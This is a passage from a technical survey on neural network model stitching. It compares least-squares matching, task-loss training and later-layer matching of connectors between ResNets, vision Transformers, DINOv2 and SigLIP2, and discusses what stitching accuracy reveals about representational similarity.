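If two target neurons each have a variance of 1, and the connector explains all of one and half of the other, the overall $R^2$ is 0.75. Multiplying the half-explained neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the target network's output unchanged, but raises the neuron's variance to 100 and lowers $R^2$ to 0.50. Dividing the activation by 10 instead would raise $R^2$ to almost 1. If the connector explained both neurons fully, neither rescaling would change $R^2$.

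With an unrestricted affine connector, the stitched network gives the same answers as before and only the score changes. Least squares fits each target neuron separately, so the new connector multiplies its output for the rescaled neuron by 10. A restricted connector can change in other ways. Take two uncorrelated source neurons with equal variance, and let the target neurons be $a_1$ and $a_1+a_2$. The best orthogonal connector rotates the source by about 27 degrees. If the second target neuron is ten times as large, the best rotation becomes 42 degrees, because errors on that neuron now dominate the total. The best low-rank and sparse connectors can shift for the same reason.

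Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, gave every channel the same variance before fitting, because channels with large activations would otherwise have dominated the error. Weighting the channels equally removes the dependence on scale, but it doesn't reflect how much the receiving network uses each channel.

This weighting cannot explain why unrestricted least-squares connectors failed in the 2021 comparison. Let $e(x)$ be the error at the join for input $x$, written as a row vector, and let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the receiving part's outputs with respect to its inputs. A small error changes the output by about $e(x)J(x)$, so the squared change in the output is about

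$$e(x)\,J(x)J(x)^\top e(x)^\top,$$

while direct matching minimises the average of $e(x)e(x)^\top$. If $J$ were the same for every input, the least-squares connector would minimise both, because it gives the best linear prediction of every weighted sum of target neurons at once. The two aims conflict because $J$ varies. An error that is harmless on one image can change the answer on another, and least squares treats both alike.

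Guijt and colleagues use the example of ReLU to argue for measuring the error at a later stage. Suppose the networks are joined just before a ReLU. If the target activation is −3 and the connector outputs −1, the squared error is 4, but the ReLU turns both values into zero, so the error has no effect. If the target activation is 0.5 and the connector outputs −0.5, the squared error is only 1, but the ReLU outputs zero instead of 0.5.

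Csiszárik and colleagues tried to correct for this on Tiny-10 by weighting the squared errors. Weights based on the gradient of the target network's output, which measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, gave no consistent improvement. Giving more weight to larger target activations improved accuracy significantly. That fits the ReLU example, since they matched Tiny-10's activations just before the ReLU, which keeps large positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

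### Starting points and local minima

Task-loss training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the networks' similarity. Csiszárik and colleagues trained connectors between pairs of Tiny-10 networks from 50 random and 50 least-squares starting points. Most runs ended with similar accuracy, but some got stuck at poor solutions. The runs with least-squares starting points did consistently well.

Csiszárik and colleagues link this to an earlier result from Li and colleagues, who used gradient descent to fit linear maps between ImageNet networks by minimising squared error. The maps predicted the first two convolutional layers reasonably well but did poorly on the next three, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute the problem to poor local minima.

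That explanation cannot be right for a linear map and a squared error, because the problem is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. Slow or badly tuned training is a more likely cause. On the fifth layer, the prediction error was 0.484 without a sparsity penalty and 0.477 with the heaviest one. A penalty cannot lower the smallest achievable error on the fitting data, and overfitting is unlikely when every image supplies 169 grid positions. The unpenalised training therefore probably stopped well short of the best map, which the least-squares formula would have found directly.

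Task-loss training does not have this guarantee. If only linear steps follow the join, the cross-entropy is a convex function of an affine connector's weights. If nonlinear layers follow, there can be separate good solutions with bad ones between them. Suppose the receiving part uses only the absolute value of a target neuron's activation $b$, which it can compute as $\max(0,b)+\max(0,-b)$. Connectors that multiply the source activation by 1 or by −1 both work perfectly, but their average multiplies it by 0 and removes the signal.

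Csiszárik and colleagues looked for such gaps between two Tiny-10 networks. They trained connectors from different random starts, kept those with a relative accuracy of at least 80%, and tested the weighted averages

$$M_\lambda=\lambda M_1+(1-\lambda)M_2,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The averages worked about as well as the individual connectors at most layers, but not at the first three, even though the individual connectors there were accurate. Two runs can therefore produce nearly the same stitching penalty with connectors that relate the two layers differently, so the weights of a single early-layer connector are weak evidence of how individual neurons correspond.

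### Why a failed fit gives only a bound

A stitched network's measured accuracy is a lower bound on what the transformation family can achieve. The 80% at ResNet-20's first convolution, for example, means that some affine connector achieves at least that much. Further attempts can raise the bound, but repeated failures don't prove that no good connector exists. Low accuracy after direct matching is even weaker evidence about the best connector, because the fitting never tried to maximise accuracy. By contrast, a low $R^2$ from the exact formula rules out a close affine match on that data.

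Balogh and Jelasity criticise task-loss training for finding similarity too easily, but they still accept its failures as evidence that two layers are dissimilar. That inference is reasonable only if the training searched thoroughly for a connector that works. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2, task-loss training reached 25.1% accuracy from a random start and 51.7% after pre-training the same connector to match the target's final features. A researcher who had tried only the random start would have greatly underestimated how well this family of connectors can perform.

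Direct matching can help decide where a longer search is worthwhile. Of the joins between a diffusion model and CLIP described earlier, those with a high least-squares error reliably performed poorly even after training. Among the low-error joins, however, *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* found only a weak link between the error and performance after training. The join with the smallest error ranked the correct item first in 48.3% of retrieval tests, compared with 49.7% for the best join.

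Self-stitching, where the connector joins a layer to itself, tests whether training can find a good connector, because the identity map is a known perfect solution. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that training on the target's outputs failed to recover this solution for ViT-Base, a vision Transformer, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. With that training setup, a low score between two different ViT-Base networks could therefore come entirely from poor optimisation.

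## How task training can make unlike layers look alike

A poor search can miss a connector that would show two layers to be compatible. Task-loss training can also make unlike layers look alike, because a connector can lead to the right answers without producing activations similar to the target's. Experiments that joined layers at very different depths gave the first clear sign of this.

### High accuracy between distant layers

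Most early stitching experiments joined corresponding layers, such as the third block of one network to the third block of another. Hernandez and colleagues (2022 workshop, 2023 preprint) instead joined every block of one network to every block of the other. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks.

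In these networks, the grid halves in height and width from each of the four stages to the next, so the connectors had to resize it. To shrink the grid, they used the learned convolution mentioned earlier, which merges each block of positions into one. To enlarge it, they copied each position into a block of identical positions and then applied a 1×1 convolution.

Hernandez and colleagues expected each source layer to work well with one or two target layers at a similar depth. Instead, each source layer worked well with almost every target layer that came no later than itself. If the source layer is block $i$ of $I$ and the target layer is block $j$ of $J$, accuracy was high, near 90%, whenever

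$$\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}.$$

Joins from an early layer to a later one did much worse. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, in both directions.

When either network was untrained, accuracy was low at most joins, which suggests that the connectors were not simply doing the classification themselves. The exceptions were joins near the input with an untrained source, where the connector could undo the little the source had done, and joins near the output with an untrained target.

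Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep most of the detail in an image, contrary to the usual view that networks discard it step by step. Alternatively, under what they call the "hacking" hypothesis, the connector may give the receiving part an input that is quite different from normal but still leads to the right class.

The design of the connector counts against the first explanation. To go from the last stage to the first, the connector enlarges the grid eightfold in each direction by copying the vector at each source position across an 8 by 8 block. Even if the source's channels held all the detail within that block, the connector could not restore it to the right positions, because all 64 vectors are identical. The receiving part normally gets edges and textures at every position, yet it classified images correctly from this coarse input.

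To test the hacking hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of connectors to minimise the squared distance to the target's activations. If the task-trained connectors were hacking the receiving part, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the second set's outputs. They were usually further away, but not always, and by less than predicted, so the result was inconclusive. Raw distance is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the activations are abnormal for the receiving part.

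A year earlier, Csiszárik and colleagues had also joined different layers of two ResNet-20s, but they stitched only from larger grids to smaller ones because they considered enlarging a grid questionable. This ruled out late-to-early joins between stages, which gave Hernandez and colleagues their surprising result.

### Similarity scores that fall as the task improves

In two other experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, accuracy and similarity did diverge. The first is the Tiny-10 experiment from the previous section, where $R^2$ fell as the stitched network improved. CKA between the connector's output and the target's activations also fell, although the starting point did not make this inevitable. The CKA values varied widely between the ten runs.

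Other measures could not track the change. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds correlated directions in two layers, gives the same result after any invertible linear map, so it does not detect the connector's effect. SVCCA fluctuated during training and on average did not follow performance.

The second experiment is the self-stitching test from the first section, which pushed CKA below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues inserted a connector that initially changed nothing into a ResNet-20 three times the usual width, then trained it for two passes over the data to minimize cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the CKA between its input and output. Connectors between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92, so by this measure the layer ended up less similar to itself than to the same layer in another network.

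The experiment shows that accurate connectors with unusual outputs exist. It doesn't show that ordinary task-loss training finds them, because the penalty pushed the connector towards low CKA.

### An affine map that carries only the class

The four-point example from earlier shows how little a connector needs to pass on. Its source activations, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, now serve as the target's. The task is to say whether the two activations have the same sign. The receiving part computes

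$$s=|b_1+b_2|-|b_1-b_2|$$

and answers "same" if $s$ is positive. In the intact network, $s$ is 2 for the first and last inputs and −2 for the other two.

The source layer comes from late in another network and retains only the answer, as a single number $y$ that is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Because $y$ is uncorrelated with each target neuron, direct matching can do no better than predicting the constant $(0,0)$. That gives an $R^2$ of 0 and a score of $s=0$, which favours neither answer.

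Task-loss training can instead find the connector

$$T(y)=(1,\,y).$$

The connector sends "same" to $(1,1)$ and "different" to $(1,-1)$. The receiving part then gets every answer right, so relative accuracy is perfect even though the source represents $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ identically. The connector's $R^2$ is −1, because it gives half the inputs the activations of a different input in the same class.

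In this first version, the connector produces only activation vectors that the target network also produces. Training with cross-entropy can push it beyond them, because the loss keeps falling as the correct answer becomes more probable. If the probability of "same" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, a score of 2 gives the right class a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The connector $T(y)=(10,\,10y)$ raises the score to 20 and lowers the loss to about 0.000000002, but its activations are ten times as large as any the target network produces.

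The same incentive exists in self-stitching. The identity map gives a loss of 0.13 and multiplying everything by 10 gives a loss near zero, so gradient descent on the labels moves away from the identity even when it starts there. Training on the target's own outputs removes this incentive but still allows $T(y)=(1,y)$, which reproduces those outputs perfectly.

With ten classes, an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten activation vectors, unless the centres are arranged in a special way (for example, all on one line). The receiving part then needs only one activation pattern per class that it classifies correctly. The last layers of a classifier are well suited as sources for such a connector because they tend to group activations by class.

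Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this idea without a source network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to make 6,000 artificial activations per class. A connector trained on these clusters reached full compatibility with a network that recognises handwritten digits. The clusters held no information except which cluster each vector belonged to.

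Smith and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two joins, 96.59% at the third and 100% at the last three. The network's own accuracy on ImageNet is 76.13%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell when they made each cluster more spread out, so that the clusters were harder to separate.

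In another experiment, they used one digit network as both source and target and shifted the labels by one, so the stitched network had to label a 0 as "1" and a 1 as "2". Connectors learned this too, especially at later layers. A connector trained on labels can therefore map the source's clusters to whichever classes the labels require, even when the target network would classify every image differently.

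### Can the method recognise the same layer?

Balogh and Jelasity turned these concerns into two checks. The first is that, within one network, no layer should be more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. The second is the layer-matching test described earlier, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for separately trained networks.

They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision Transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and compared the outputs of all 8 ResNet blocks or all 12 Transformer blocks. Every connector was affine, and task-loss training started from the direct match. The table shows how often each method identified the right layer.

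| Method of choosing | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | ViT-Ti, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training, highest accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, highest accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, smallest error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
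| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Random choice | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Within one network, task-loss training was right for 51 of 80 ResNet layers and 29 of 120 Transformer layers. Direct matching was right for every layer. Since task-loss training started from the result of direct matching, the training itself must have caused the failures.

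The same-network check is easy for most of the other methods because a layer compared with itself gets the best possible score, such as a CKA of 1 or a distance of 0. Results between networks are more mixed. Direct matching does much better on ResNets when layers are chosen by matching error instead of the stitched network's accuracy. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions that matter most in a layer, does no better than chance.

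The individual ResNet scores follow the same pattern as those of Hernandez and colleagues. Connecting the last block to any earlier block gave a relative accuracy of 1.00. This was true even for the first block, where an image passes through all eight blocks, then the connector, then blocks 2 to 8 again. Connecting the first block to the last gave a relative accuracy of only 0.40.

### Detecting activations the target never produces

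Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the connectors were producing out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that the receiving part gets when the target network runs normally. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each layer. It is a full-sized classifier that takes that layer's activations as input and predicts the image's class. Its raw class scores $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ give an energy,

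$$E=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{10}e^{z_c},$$

which is low when at least one class has a high score. If one score is 25 and the rest are 0, the energy is −25. If all ten are 5, it is about −7.3.

After training the detector to classify, they fine-tuned it on activations from the intact target network. The training penalised energies above −25 for images resembling CIFAR-10 and energies below −7 for a large set of unrelated images, so the detector learned to give low energy to familiar activations and high energy to unfamiliar ones.

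They then compared the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the target's real activations using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen real activation. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two completely. The table gives some results for joins within a ResNet-18.

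| Source block | Target block | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

In the clearest case, the join from block 8 to block 1, the stitched network is as accurate as the original, but the detector can distinguish every connector output from a real activation. It can also distinguish most outputs when block 6 is joined to itself, even though a perfect connector was available from the start. One possible cause is that scaling up the activations lowers the loss, as in the example above.

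Out-of-distribution activations explain only part of the high accuracy, however. Of the 64 joins that Balogh and Jelasity report for ResNet-18, 47 have a relative accuracy of at least 0.95. Of these 47, 20 have a detector AUROC of 0.90 or more, but 8 have one between 0.50 and 0.60, and some of those 8 connect different blocks, such as block 5 to block 4. All 17 of the less accurate joins have an AUROC of at least 0.90, so unusual activations are common in both failed and successful joins. Still, high accuracy doesn't guarantee normal activations, which is enough to undermine relative accuracy as a measure of how closely two representations match.

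The AUROC of 0.10 for block 8 joined to block 7 means that the detector usually gives these outputs lower energy than real activations, so they score as more typical. A connector that exaggerates the evidence for one class could cause this, because a high class score lowers the energy. The detector can still distinguish such outputs from real activations. However, an AUROC near 0.5 would not prove that a connector's outputs are normal, because the detector was fine-tuned to recognise activations from unrelated images, and a connector's outputs may be unusual in other ways.

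At target block 1, the AUROC was 0.55 for source 1 and 0.53 for source 2, then jumped to 1.00 for all later sources. Only the first two blocks have the same grid size as the target, so resizing might have caused the jump. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built a ResNet whose grid never shrinks. Distant layers still joined with high accuracy, and their activations were still out of distribution. The same was true of the Transformers, in which every layer has the same shape. In a shorter ImageNet test without the detector, distant Transformer layers also joined with high accuracy after only five passes of training.

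As its objective suggests, direct matching produced connectors with high accuracy only when the detector classified their outputs as normal.

### Does direct matching track function?

A measure that keeps activations normal must also reflect how useful they are, so Balogh and Jelasity used two tests that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had developed in 2021. Both define the usefulness of a representation as the accuracy $F$ of a simple linear classifier trained on it. The version with the highest $F$ serves as the reference, $A$. The tests then compute the rank correlation, across all other versions $B$, between the loss of accuracy, $|F(A)-F(B)|$, and the measured dissimilarity between $A$ and $B$. A correlation of 1 means that both quantities put the versions in the same order.

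In the sensitivity test, the versions are copies of one layer reduced to lower and lower rank. A good measure should change when this removes useful information. The specificity test uses all layers of several networks trained from different random starts. A good measure should change with differences in depth that affect $F$, but not with differences that come only from the random start. The table shows Spearman rank correlations for ImageNet networks.

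| Measure | Sensitivity, ResNet-18 | Sensitivity, ViT-Ti | Specificity, ResNet-18 | Specificity, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Direct matching, error | 0.75 | 0.90 | not significant | 0.64 |
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Direct matching scored by accuracy is the most consistent measure. Its correlation was never below 0.86 across these networks and others trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. CKA's correlation dropped to 0.63 in one sensitivity test, and the correlations for the Procrustes distance and the direct-matching error were each not significant in at least one specificity test.

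The tests give direct matching an advantage by scoring it by accuracy, because the quantity it has to track is also an accuracy. More importantly, the tests did not include task-loss training, so they support direct matching as a measure but don't show that it tracks function better than task-loss training does.

The results also show that neither matching error nor accuracy is always the better score for direct matching. On ResNets, matching error was much better than accuracy for identifying the corresponding layer in another CIFAR-10 network, but it failed the specificity test on ImageNet, where accuracy did very well.

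### Is recognising the layer a fair demand?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that direct matching is the better compromise between comparing activations and comparing function. The evidence is fairly strong for ResNets, but for Transformers it depends on the check. Within one network, direct matching always found the right layer, while task-loss training usually picked a wrong one. Between networks, when both methods are scored by accuracy, direct matching found the right layer 11.85% of the time and task-loss training 10.00%, compared with 8.33% for random choice. Even CKA found it only about a third of the time.

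This may reflect a property of Transformers more than a flaw in the measures. Raghu and colleagues had already found that the layers of a vision Transformer resemble one another more than those of a ResNet do. If neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable, choosing the wrong one is a small mistake, but the checks count it as a complete failure.

Small differences in accuracy make this worse. Many of the ResNet joins have relative accuracies between 0.99 and 1.00. A difference of 0.001 corresponds to about nine of the 10,000 test images, so the choice of the "most similar" layer can depend on a few images. Relative accuracy can also exceed 1, because another layer can score higher than the layer itself if it makes the classes easier to separate. On a purely functional view, that is a legitimate result. Measuring agreement with the target's outputs would avoid this problem, because the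 identity connector gives perfect agreement and no other layer can do better.

Another objection is that the checks treat a one-way test as a measure of similarity in both directions. In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, the first version of their paper on invariance-aware stitching, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found that averaging the two directions was enough to identify the right layer in self-stitching. Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet-18 scores support this. The join from block 8 to block 1 scores 1.00, but the reverse scores 0.40, for an average of 0.70. After averaging, each of the first six blocks is most similar to itself, and blocks 7 and 8 tie to two decimal places.

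Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that late layers still join well to early ones when the connector learns from the target's later activations, without labels or class probabilities. They conclude that the high accuracy reflects how the networks function and is not just a by-product of training on the task. They add that the comparison may have been unfair to direct matching, which learned from only 100 images and did not update the averages in the networks' normalisation layers, whereas their own task-trained connectors did.

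These findings are compatible if we separate two meanings of "similar". The high scores are correct in the sense that a late layer holds the information the early receiving part needs to name the class, and a simple map can deliver it. They are misleading only as evidence that the two layers represent an image in the same way. Mai and colleagues cite this loss of fidelity to support their own alternative to training on the task alone.

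Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure of task-loss training as evidence of dissimilarity, and the join from block 1 to block 8 shows why. The connector could produce any activations, and most of its outputs were abnormal, yet the stitched network reached only 40% of the target's accuracy. An affine map evidently could not substitute for the seven blocks it replaced. Random clusters failed at the first two joins of the ImageNet network, but this is weaker evidence because Smith and colleagues did not tune the training and suspect that a somewhat longer run might have succeeded.

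## Matching the target network's later activations

Some objectives train a connector by comparing the stitched network with the intact target network at layers after the join. They fall between direct matching, which compares activations at the join, and task-loss training, which evaluates the final output. Like direct matching, they need no labels, but they run the receiving part during fitting and pass gradients back through it, as task-loss training does.

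### A loss with one term per layer

Athanasiadis and colleagues call their version functional latent alignment. Suppose the target network has $k$ layers, the last of which is the classifier, and the join comes after layer $j$. Let $b_l(x)$ be the target's activations at layer $l$, and $\hat b_l(x)$ the stitched network's activations at the same layer, so that $\hat b_j(x)$ is the connector's output. The connector minimises

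$$\mathbb E_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1}C_l\,\frac{\|\hat b_l(x)-b_l(x)\|}{\|b_l(x)\|}\right],\qquad C_l\ge 0,\quad \sum_l C_l=1.$$

Each term is the relative error at one layer, so an error of length 2 in a vector of length 10 counts as 0.2. Dividing by the vector's length keeps layers with large activations from dominating the sum. The sum stops before the classifier, and the weights $C_l$ are equal by default. In practice, the loss compares activations only at the positions used for joins in the experiments. ResNet-18 has nine such positions, so a join at the first gives nine terms and a join at the eighth gives two.

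Putting all the weight on the first term ($C_j=1$) gives direct matching, apart from the scaling. Putting it all on the last term gives nearly the final-feature matching of Mai and colleagues, which minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\|\hat b_{k-1}(x)-b_{k-1}(x)\|^2\Big].$$

Mai and colleagues square the distance and do not divide it by the length of the target's vector. Their formula also covers the final vectors of all tokens, whereas Athanasiadis and colleagues compare only the class token at the end of a Transformer.

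These details matter when no connector fits perfectly. Suppose a target neuron's activation is 1 on one input and 10 on another, and the source network's activations don't distinguish the two inputs, so the connector must output the same value for both. Squared error is lowest at 5.5, the average. Relative error is lowest at 1, because predicting 5.5 gives a relative error of 4.5 on the smaller activation, while predicting 1 matches the smaller activation exactly and misses the larger one by 9, a relative error of only 0.9.

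A second example shows what the later terms add. Let the target have three activations at the join, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. The next layer passes on $b_1$ and $b_2$ and ignores $b_3$, and the output is $b_1+b_2$. Three connectors each miss the target by a distance of 1, in different directions:

| Error at the join | Distance at the join | Distance at the next layer | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
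| $(0,\,0,\,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.71,\,-0.71,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three connectors score the same under direct matching. Training on the outputs rules out only the connector in the bottom row. Matching the next layer selects the one in the top row, which alone leaves the target's later computation unchanged. Athanasiadis and colleagues used three similar connectors to motivate the method in the first version of their paper.

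### DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on satellite images

Mai and colleagues tested the objectives on the large versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which each have 24 layers. At the input sizes they chose, both networks divide an image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, so every patch token in one has a counterpart in the other. The connector is a small nonlinear network that processes each token separately. The experiment used 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images in 62 categories from fMoW, a collection of satellite photographs labelled by land use, such as "airfield" or "port".

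Neither DINOv2 nor SigLIP2 has a classifier for these categories, so Mai and colleagues trained a linear one on the final features. Only this classifier and the connector change during fitting. The baseline is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier trained on an intact network, which reaches 46.7% accuracy for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2.

The table shows percentage accuracy with DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the target. In the first two rows, the connector learns without labels, and a linear probe then measures how useful the stitched network's features are. In the last two rows, task-loss training starts from the connector learned by matching.

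| How the connector was fitted | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| Final-feature matching | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| Task loss, random start | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Task loss after direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Task loss after final-feature matching | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

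At layer 2, the stitched network does far worse than either intact network when its connector is trained on task loss from a random start, while both kinds of matching come close to SigLIP2's baseline. Final-feature matching beats direct matching at all six joins. Its lead at layer 2 is only 2 points, or about 32 test images, which would be weak evidence alone.

Pre-training on the final features helps task-loss training most at the early joins, adding 26.6 points at layer 2 and 3.2 at layer 22. (The paper gives the layer-6 result as 59.8% in two places and 55.8% in two others. With the lower figure, direct matching would be the better starting point there.) The other direction, from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, also shows the largest gain at layer 2:

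| Start for task-loss training | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Direct matching | 35.8 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Final-feature matching | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

For the small network Tiny-10, starting from a least-squares match was enough to avoid poor solutions. In these larger networks, a direct match was a poor starting point at layer 2 in both directions, and slightly worse than a random start in one direction.

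### How a small error grows

Mai and colleagues also measured how far the stitched network's features were from the target's, using joins from SigLIP2 to DINOv2. After direct matching, the distance at the join was only about 0.001, but the distance at the last layer was much larger, especially for early joins. Final-feature matching greatly reduced the last-layer distance for early joins and kept the distance at the join about as small as direct matching did.

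The frozen layers can turn a small error into a large one. Let $e$ again be the error at the join, written as a row vector, and let $J_l$ contain the derivatives for layer $l$ alone. For small errors,

$$\hat b_{k-1}-b_{k-1}\approx e\,J_{j+1}J_{j+2}\cdots J_{k-1}.$$

If each layer enlarged the error by 15%, the error from a join at layer 2 of 24 would grow by a factor of about 22 over the remaining 22 layers, compared with only 1.3 over the two layers that remain after a join at layer 22.

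Raw distances can also grow because activations get larger with depth, so comparing a distance of 0.001 at the join with a larger one at the last layer exaggerates the problem. Comparing early and late joins at the same final layer avoids this, and early joins still do worse.

Experiments on language models show similar growth, although none of them involved stitching. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small changes to a single token's vector, which grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. An error at an early join would therefore pass through the layers where growth is fastest. In the middle layers, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, as the formula predicts.

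The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, altered the activations of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. At each of eight middle layers, they moved every token's vector by a distance of 5, either by rotating it or by changing its length. Over the eight layers after the last alteration, the accumulated error roughly tripled, from 35.9 to 123.8 for rotations and from 12.7 to 38.9 for changes of length. Rotations raised the next-token loss by 3.76 and changes of length raised it by 0.70, although the squared error of each change, measured where it was made, would be the same for both.

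Direct matching may still be good enough when the join is not too early. Chen and colleagues found that minimizing squared error at the join was sufficient to train their affine connectors between language models, but they mostly joined middle layers.

Error growth doesn't fully explain the accuracy figures. If it did, final-feature matching would help most at early joins, but from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 its lead over direct matching was smallest at layer 2 and largest at layer 18 (10.4 points). One possible reason is that the linear probe is trained anew on the stitched network's final features, so it can correct for errors that only rotate or stretch them.

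### Why training on labels struggles at early joins

Mai and colleagues suggest that the task-loss gradient weakens on its way back through the frozen layers. For the connector's output, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\hat b_j}=\nabla_{\hat b_{k-1}}\,J_{k-1}^\top\cdots J_{j+1}^\top.$$

These matrices also carry errors forwards, so gradients can grow in a direction where errors grow strongly. The growth of errors therefore makes it unlikely that gradients weaken uniformly.

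Mai and colleagues also describe the problem as poorly conditioned, which is more accurate. A product of many matrices typically stretches some directions and shrinks others. If it multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, the squared error at the last layer curves 10,000 times as steeply along the first direction as along the second. Plain gradient descent with a step small enough for the steep direction then progresses 10,000 times more slowly along the flat one.

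Depth cannot be the only obstacle to task-loss training, because final-feature matching succeeds even though its gradients pass through the same frozen layers. But final-feature matching has far more guidance for each image, since it compares 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, while task-loss training has only one label. The label's signal also passes through a single pooled vector and a classifier that is still being trained.

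*Stitching for Neuroevolution* (Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar trouble with convolutional networks. It describes task-loss training as prone to failure when the two layers' activations have very different means and variances. Measuring the error directly at the join gave better-behaved gradients and trained such connectors successfully.

### What a failed fit can mean

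The result from a random start at layer 2 greatly understates how well this kind of connector can perform. Further training on the task loss also lowered the layer 2 accuracy of the connector fitted by direct matching from 49.4% to 33.1%. The new classifier may have sent misleading gradients to the connector early in training. Overfitting may also have contributed, since these are test accuracies and the training set was small. Mai and colleagues tried only three learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.01, so a more careful search might have done better.

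The failure of ViT-Base to recover the identity connector, described earlier, probably has a similar explanation. Athanasiadis and colleagues started each connector from a least-squares fit on 500 images. When a layer is joined to itself, that fit should already be very close to the identity, so training on the target's outputs most likely moved the connector away from this perfect solution. They saw a milder version of this effect in ResNet-18.

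Final-feature matching does not fully remove the problem. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to itself at layer 6, two-stage training gave 41.5%, although a connector that changed nothing would have given the intact network's 46.7%. For SigLIP2, the figures were 50.5% and 53.5%. The connector can leave these activations unchanged if its hidden layer is at least as wide as the network's layers, so task training again produced a worse connector than one known to exist.

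Much of the rise in scores with depth between different networks could come from the connector's position. Mai and colleagues suggest that early joins do worse because early layers hold features specific to each network's original training, while later layers hold more transferable ones. But DINOv2 joined to itself also improves, from 41.5% at layer 6 to 69.9% at layer 22, even though the two representations are identical at every depth. A late connector may be easier to train and can adapt the features to satellite images more directly.

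A low score after task-loss training is better evidence of dissimilarity if self-stitching at the same layer succeeds with the same training setup, and if training still fails when the connector is initialized from either direct matching or final-feature matching. Even then, the result applies only to the connectors tested. For example, the much lower score of Mai and colleagues' linear connector at layer 2 could reflect a real limit of linear maps or another failure to find a good one.

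### Comparisons on smaller networks

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared direct matching, functional latent alignment and training on the target's outputs, using affine connectors and the same starting point for all three. They joined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to itself, to a copy trained from a different random start, to one that had first learned without labels, and to one that had learned to recognise classes from the colour of an added pixel. Functional latent alignment and training on the outputs gave similar agreement with the target's predictions, and direct matching gave less.

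Functional latent alignment closes most of the gap between direct matching and output training using activations inside the receiving part. It never uses the target's class probabilities, so the gap does not come only from access to the outputs.

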